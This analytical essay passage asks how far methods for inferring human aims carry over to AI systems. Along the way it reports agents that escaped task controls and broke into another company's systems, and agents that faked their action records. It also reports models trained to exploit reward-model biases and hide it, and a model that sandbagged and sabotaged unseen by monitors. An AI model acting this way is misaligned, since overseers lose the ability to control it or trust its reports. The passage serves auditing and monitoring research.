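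Safety training is another explanation. Claude 3 Opus often refused to play when the pain was "extremely intense", saying it would not encourage self-harm even hypothetically. It seems to have treated the game as a request for something dangerous. It refused much less often when the pain was "excruciating", and Command R+ went back to taking the points at that level. Keeling and colleagues suspect these models misunderstood the scale. An agent averse to pain could also misread a word, but the mistake shows how much the result depends on vocabulary.

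Models make similar trade-offs when someone else would feel the pain. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) tested whether models would accept money on behalf of a user who would have to suffer for it. For pain at half the user's tolerance, Llama, Gemini, DeepSeek and Claude began to accept at between €1 and €5. GPT-4o's threshold was almost €150, and Mixtral refused. These choices don't show that the models feel the user's pain, and the trade-offs in Keeling and colleagues' game are no better evidence of feeling on their own, because the same knowledge about people could produce both.

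Keeling and colleagues are similarly cautious about inferring feeling from trade-offs. In animals, that inference also relies on bodies, nervous systems and a shared evolutionary history. A language model has none of these, and in the game it combines pieces of text instead of signals from different senses. They think the trade-offs suggest that some models represent how strongly pain and pleasure motivate people. A model might use this representation to imitate a person without being motivated by it. Or the representation might motivate the model, and even then the model might feel nothing. The choices in the game fit all of these possibilities.

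A later paper, *Beyond Mimicry* (2025), replaces the words "pain" and "pleasure" with things that might plausibly matter to a language model, such as deletion or time to use as it likes. This avoids the confusing scale, but "deletion" is still a word in a prompt, and human writing contains many stories about machines that fear it. *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026) uses the original prompts to trace how one model arrives at its choice. This could show whether a representation of pain helps cause the choice. To learn whether the model wants to avoid pain or is working out what a person would do, researchers would also have to find out what else that representation does.

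## Where does the comparison between humans and AI systems hold, and where does it fail?

Ruth's choices leave her aims uncertain for several reasons, only some of which depend on her being human. Different reward functions can fit the same choices, and because this follows from algebra alone, it holds for AI systems too. Other difficulties arise because nobody recorded Ruth's childhood or can read her mind, and developers can partly overcome the equivalent difficulties with AI systems. The arguments from pain are the hardest to apply to a machine because they may depend on how pain feels.

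### What holds for any agent

Reward shaping leaves a softmax agent's choices unchanged because certain terms cancel, whether the agent is a person or a program. The proof that some planner can connect any reward function to any policy assumes even less about the agent, only that it has a policy. An observer could describe a thermostat as trying to keep a room at 20 degrees, or as trying to avoid 20 degrees and always choosing the wrong action.

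Machines' errors can also look like aims. A coding assistant that deletes a file its user needs may have misread the instruction, or it may have been removing a test that its code kept failing. If it deletes the file every time it is given the task, an observer who allows only for random errors will conclude that it wanted the file gone.

People use the shared assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann describe to distinguish one another's aims from their mistakes, but even these assumptions vary. In 1984, Joan Miller found that Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour.

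It is much less clear which assumptions suit a language model. If Ruth praises a friend's dreadful poem, most people will guess that she is being kind. A model that praises it may have poor judgement, or may be giving the sort of answer that earned high scores in training. Human experience of kindness doesn't help much in choosing between these explanations. The logical problem is the same for people and machines, but the assumptions people use to interpret each other are less reliable for machines.

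### Knowing what trained the system

Developers know far more about an AI system's history than anyone knows about Ruth's. They can look up which answers earned a reward, whereas nobody kept a record of her father's shouting. The training record identifies the reward signal in the situations that came up during training. It is also evidence against any aim that would have led to low scores in those situations, but several aims may have led to equally good scores.

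Langosco, Koch and colleagues showed this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game where a character runs from left to right past monsters and pits. The agent got a reward for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still dodged the obstacles well, but it often ignored the coin and ran to the end. This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for something its trainers didn't intend.

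In another of their games, the agent got a reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. The training levels had more chests than keys, so every key was useful. In levels with more keys than chests, the agent went on collecting keys it didn't need, apparently because it had learned to value keys for themselves and not just as a means of opening chests.

The reward signal was correct throughout training, but even with a complete record of the rewards and choices, an observer couldn't have told whether the CoinRun agent was after the coin or the right-hand end. The researchers reduced this ambiguity by putting the coin in a random place in a small percentage of the training levels, which made the failure much rarer.

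Rohin Shah and colleagues described more cases later in 2022, including one without reinforcement learning. They gave a language model examples in which a helper asked for the values of two unknown numbers and then did a sum. Given a sum with no unknowns, the model still asked a needless question. The examples fitted both "ask for what you need" and "always ask something first" equally well.

A developer can also change an AI system's training and observe the effect on its behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, wants investigators to be able to search training data for earlier incidents and recommends removing parts of the data to see how behaviour changes. Nobody can raise Ruth again without the shouting. Even if somebody could, and the second Ruth stayed at parties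 until midnight, we would learn only what caused the first Ruth's habit of leaving early, not whether she now leaves because she is afraid or because she likes her bed.

### Copies and constructed situations

Copying a system prevents one test from affecting the next. Ms. Introvert's interview exhausted her, so it couldn't show what she wanted beforehand. If she were a program, an experimenter could interview one copy and leave another alone with a telephone. The experimenter could also repeat a choice many times from exactly the same starting point to estimate its probability precisely.

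More precise probabilities don't solve the basic problem, because the identification results already assume unlimited data. A million copies of the café agent would all walk in and sit down, whether they liked the table or only liked walking in.

Observing an agent in new situations is more useful. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that we could learn what Alice wants from a poker game by watching her play when she knows Bob's cards. If she calls only with the better hand, she seems to want the money. If she calls only with the worse hand, she seems to want Bob to win. A tester can put a machine in thousands of situations like this and choose what information it has, which helps to separate its aims from its beliefs. But the tester still has to assume that the agent is trying to get what it wants.

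The tester also has to think of the right situations. Suppose 20 features of a game always accompanied the reward in training. If the agent values each feature independently, the tester might need only 20 tests, each changing one feature. If its response to each feature can depend on all the others, there are about a million combinations (2²⁰) to test. Real situations have far more than 20 features, so the tester can rule out the aims she suspects but not every aim that fits the training.

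### Looking inside

The program that runs a language model is fairly short and would be the same if the model had different aims, so we can't learn those aims by reading it. The differences would be in the model's billions of learned numbers, which aren't divided into a planner and a reward function.

*Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* describes AI agents whose code stores the world model and the value function separately. An engineer could find the value function in memory and still be unable to interpret it, because it scores patterns in a world model that nobody has labelled. It would also contain values rather than rewards, so she would still have to separate the agent's ends from its means.

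If changing the scores a program gives its options changes its choice, we can rule out the fixed-habit account. But even clear labels in the code can't rule out the reversed account, so we need an assumption about what counts as wanting before we can say that the program wants the options it scores highly.

Researchers can learn more by changing a system's internal activity and watching what it does. In 2023, Alexander Turner and colleagues studied one of the networks from the goal misgeneralisation experiments, which had learned to find cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When it was placed elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. The researchers found parts of the network that tracked the cheese's position, and could often send the agent somewhere else by changing the activity in those parts.

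This is strong evidence that the agent used the cheese's position to choose its route, and its movements alone couldn't have shown that so directly. But it doesn't show whether a trip to the corner was a mistake by an agent that wanted cheese or a success for one that also wanted corners. To settle that, we again have to decide which of its choices to count as errors.

### Finding an aim that researchers planted

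To test how well these methods work together, researchers need a system whose objective they already know. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model a hidden objective and asked other researchers to find it.

Marks and colleagues trained an AI model to do whatever a *reward model*, the program that scores answers during training, would rate highly, even when users wouldn't want it. They first trained the model on invented documents describing about fifty biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. The model also exploited biases described only in the documents, which suggests that it had learned a general objective and not just a list of habits.

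Four teams investigated the model without knowing how Anthropic had trained it. The three that could examine its internal activity and training data found the objective. The fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that the successful teams relied heavily on samples of the training data.

The comparison shows that wider access can reveal an aim that conversation doesn't, but not how much each kind of access contributed, because the fourth team, the only one with restricted access, lacked both the training data and the model's internals. The task was also easier than it might be in practice, since documents in the training data described the biases, and an aim that developed by accident might have no such documents. *AuditBench* (2026) has since tested auditing methods on other models with hidden behaviours.

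### Inferring motives in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's models got past controls during cybersecurity tests and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Nobody had planned the break-in. To work out why it happened, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied the agents' messages and about 1,300 records of their actions and written reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

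Each agent had to break into a piece of software through a particular flaw and retrieve a secret code, called a flag, as proof. Many of the tasks were impossible. The agents soon found a way to calculate the flags without doing the tasks, but they thought the scorer would read their records and fail them for cheating. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, the scorer would not have done this, and the agents could have passed by submitting the calculated flags.

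The agents had answers that would pass, but they chose not to submit them and attacked another company. Judging by their reasoning, they were hoping to learn how to deceive a scorer that didn't exist. An observer who assumed that they knew the rules would be misled, and might conclude that they didn't care about passing. The agents' belief in the scorer was the same kind of mistake as Ruth's belief about the last bus, but here the investigators could read the false belief in the agents' own words.

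An AI analyst classified the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, and found that 97 mentioned wanting information about the scorer or access to it. For about 60 agents, this seemed to be the main motive. About 30 seemed mainly to want solutions or records of earlier attempts, although stealing answers would be a more natural guess at what the agents wanted. The two motives were hard to separate, because an agent might want old records to learn how the scorer worked. The investigators didn't have time to check the classifications carefully.

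Both motives concern means to an end. We can learn a lot from the agents' reasoning about what they hoped to get from Hugging Face, but less about why they wanted to pass, or whether they wanted to pass for its own sake.

Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to gather information for others, and described this as helping their peers. How much this reveals about their concern for others depends on what they gave up. An agent that thinks it has only a 2% chance of passing might give up that chance even if it cared only slightly about the others' success. Several of the volunteers already believed that the scorer would fail them. Another agent cancelled a similar experiment because it thought the risk to its own task outweighed the small benefit. The agents may have cared about one another, but their sacrifices don't show that they cared much.

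Written reasoning has an advantage over the explanations people give after acting, because the agent writes it before acting and may use it to choose the action. In this case it may have been more reliable than the record of actions. Of the agents whose records the investigators had, about 7% managed to fake parts of those records, though only in small experiments. They showed little interest in altering their reasoning.

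The investigation still had serious limits. The investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of the material, and found that it made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying. About 5% of the attacking agents also ran on this model, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them. Repeating an experiment also requires access to the system, and the other 95% or so of the agents were copies of an internal research model that the investigators couldn't question or run again. OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either.

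### When a system recognises a test

Tests that use constructed situations can mislead researchers if the AI system can tell it is being tested. People also behave better when they know someone is watching. But researchers depend on tests much more to learn about a new AI system than about a person, and the system may have read about similar tests during training.

Suppose a system misbehaves in 20% of real situations but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 95% of tests. It will misbehave in 0.05 × 20% = 1% of tests. From that figure, a tester can't distinguish this system from one that misbehaves 1% of the time everywhere. More tests of the same kind will only make the 1% estimate more precise.

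Choices in recognisable tests show what a system does when it thinks someone is testing it. As with the salt-avoiding rats, the observer has seen only that one condition. The system might treat tests as puzzles with a right answer, without trying to deceive anyone.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a test based on the Hugging Face incident. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, while the newer GPT-6 Astra never did. Astra may have learned to respect the limits of its task or to recognise this kind of test. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) gives some support for the first explanation. In a simulation using more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many warnings as Sol for more serious misbehaviour. Those tasks were presumably closer to ordinary work, though a model might recognise a simulation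 too.

A tester could look for signs of recognition in the model's written reasoning, as the investigators looked for motives. But OpenAI found that this reasoning has become harder to monitor. Astra can control what it writes better than Sol could, and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI told it to avoid detection, it could deliberately do badly on tests, and sometimes carry out sabotage, without its monitors noticing. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* quotes another finding, that just telling the model about a monitor can make it write much less.

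Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, so it shows what the model can do more clearly than what it usually does. OpenAI has seen no sign of the model hiding its reasoning inside innocent text, which suggests that evasion may mostly be possible on tasks that need little reasoning. Still, the company says the results show a need for auditing methods that go beyond reading a model's reasoning. The Stack quotes Tomek Korbak of OpenAI as saying that this kind of monitoring "has no good substitute now".

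Even reasoning that looks helpful can be ambiguous. A forum post, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, suggests that Astra might have read a research paper that describes easily monitored reasoning as good, and might write that way because it expects researchers to approve. The post calls this speculation, but nobody could rule it out by reading the reasoning alone.

An AI developer can start with much better evidence than Ruth's observer, who never had access to her private thoughts, but can lose some of that evidence as the system improves. The developer can respond by making tests more realistic, or by searching for an internal representation of being in a test and suppressing it. After suppressing it, the developer would have to check that this hadn't also changed the system's aims.

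### What the argument from pain would require

Not every objection from pain requires an AI system to feel anything. The objection that an agent may leave a place without wanting to arrive anywhere in particular applies to any agent that is trying to get out of a bad position. The agents that attacked Hugging Face are a reasonable example. Many of them had impossible tasks, and they would apparently have gone anywhere they expected to find information about the scorer. Their choice of target therefore reveals little about how they regarded Hugging Face.

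Locke's argument and the evidence about choosing in pain apply to an AI system only if it has a state that lasts for a while, that it tries to end, and that changes its other choices in the meantime. To reproduce Ruth's mistake about her toothache, the system must also underestimate this state when it isn't in it. Finding an internal state that had these effects in many different tasks, even when the prompt didn't mention pain, would be better evidence than seeing the system give up points to avoid a pain described in a prompt, which isn't enough.

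A negative reward in training is not obviously a state of this kind. Ruth's toothache both hurts and trains her, but a language model in ordinary use usually receives no reward signal, because its training has finished. If it acts like someone in pain when there is no signal, the cause must be something it learned.

Claims about agony, such as Parfit's, also require that the state feel bad. Some philosophers think pain is whatever guides an agent's attention, learning and efforts to escape in the right way. On their view, a machine could be in pain without nerves or a body. Others think feeling depends on biology, or at least on something current systems lack. They can point to the nervous systems and evolutionary history that people share with animals but not with language models.

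Researchers could train a model on text that never mentions pain or suffering, and test whether it still develops a state that it tries to escape. If it did, that would rule out simple imitation of what people write about pain. It wouldn't show that the state felt like anything, so people who disagree about the nature of feeling would still disagree about the model.

If AI systems feel nothing, the arguments about agony don't apply to them. The arguments about behaviour still do, because a system could give something up to leave a state, and misjudge that state beforehand, without suffering.

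### Needs without a body

The rats' behaviour misled observers because their desires depended on a state, their sodium level, that never varied in training. A language model can't run short of sodium, but a machine can have other states that affect its desires in the same way. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* describes a design in which one part of a system predicts the effects of a plan, such as eating a lot, and another rates how desirable those effects are now. Hunger changes these ratings without any new learning. An engineer could build an AI system this way and replace hunger with a control that its supervisors could adjust.

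The agents in the Hugging Face incident had limited budgets. For the riskiest experiments, agents sought out others that had little budget left. An agent near the end of its budget may act differently because it wants different things, or just because it has less to lose. An observer studying how hunger changes a person's choices often has to wait until the person is hungry, but a developer who knows that budget matters can set an agent's budget at any level and compare the results.

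### Which agent has the reward function?

Many arguments about human desire assume that the same person persists over time. Ruth's failure to prepare for a toothache while she is calm looks like a mistake because she is the one who will have it. It is less clear what would count as a language model's later self, because an observer could treat the agent as one run of the model, the role it is playing, or all runs of the same model together.

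Whether copies of an AI system count as one agent or many can change the inferred reward function. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of passing its task, but by ending its run early it could raise each of 100 other copies' chances by one percentage point. On average, it would lose half a pass and the others would gain one pass in total. Ending the run is generous if each run is a separate agent, but self-interested if all the copies are one agent, like Ruth giving up one party to enjoy several later ones.

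A tester could check whether the agent makes the same sacrifice for copies of a different model. If it does, loyalty to its own copies can't be the whole explanation. If it doesn't, it may regard its copies as itself, or it may prefer agents that resemble it. The same difficulty can arise with people, as it did with the man who didn't care about his future Tuesdays. But people have one body and a continuous memory, which usually make it clear whose choices to combine, whereas developers can copy a model, erase its memory of a conversation and give it a new role within seconds.

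The table gives a verdict on each premise.

| Premise in the human case | Does it hold for AI systems? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Different rewards can fit the same choices | Yes | The mathematics is the same |
| Errors can look like aims | Yes | Behaviour doesn't come with its errors marked |
| Shared assumptions help to separate the two | Less well | People have little experience of minds unlike their own |
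| The observer doesn't know the training signal | Often not | Developers have records, but a known signal can produce several aims |
| The observer can't repeat a choice exactly | Not if the system is still available | Copies remove the effects of earlier tests, but not the basic ambiguity |
| The observer can choose only a few test situations | Much less so | Developers can build many, but can't test every possible aim |
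| The observer can't see the agent's thoughts | Partly | Internal evidence helps, but needs interpretation |
| Behaviour under observation is typical | Less safely | A system may recognise a test |
| Wanting to leave differs from wanting to arrive | Yes | This requires no feeling |
| Pain feels bad | Uncertain | Behaviour and words can't settle it |
| Bodily needs change desires | In structure | Other internal states could play the same part |
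| One lasting self makes the choices | Uncertain | Runs, roles and copies give different answers |
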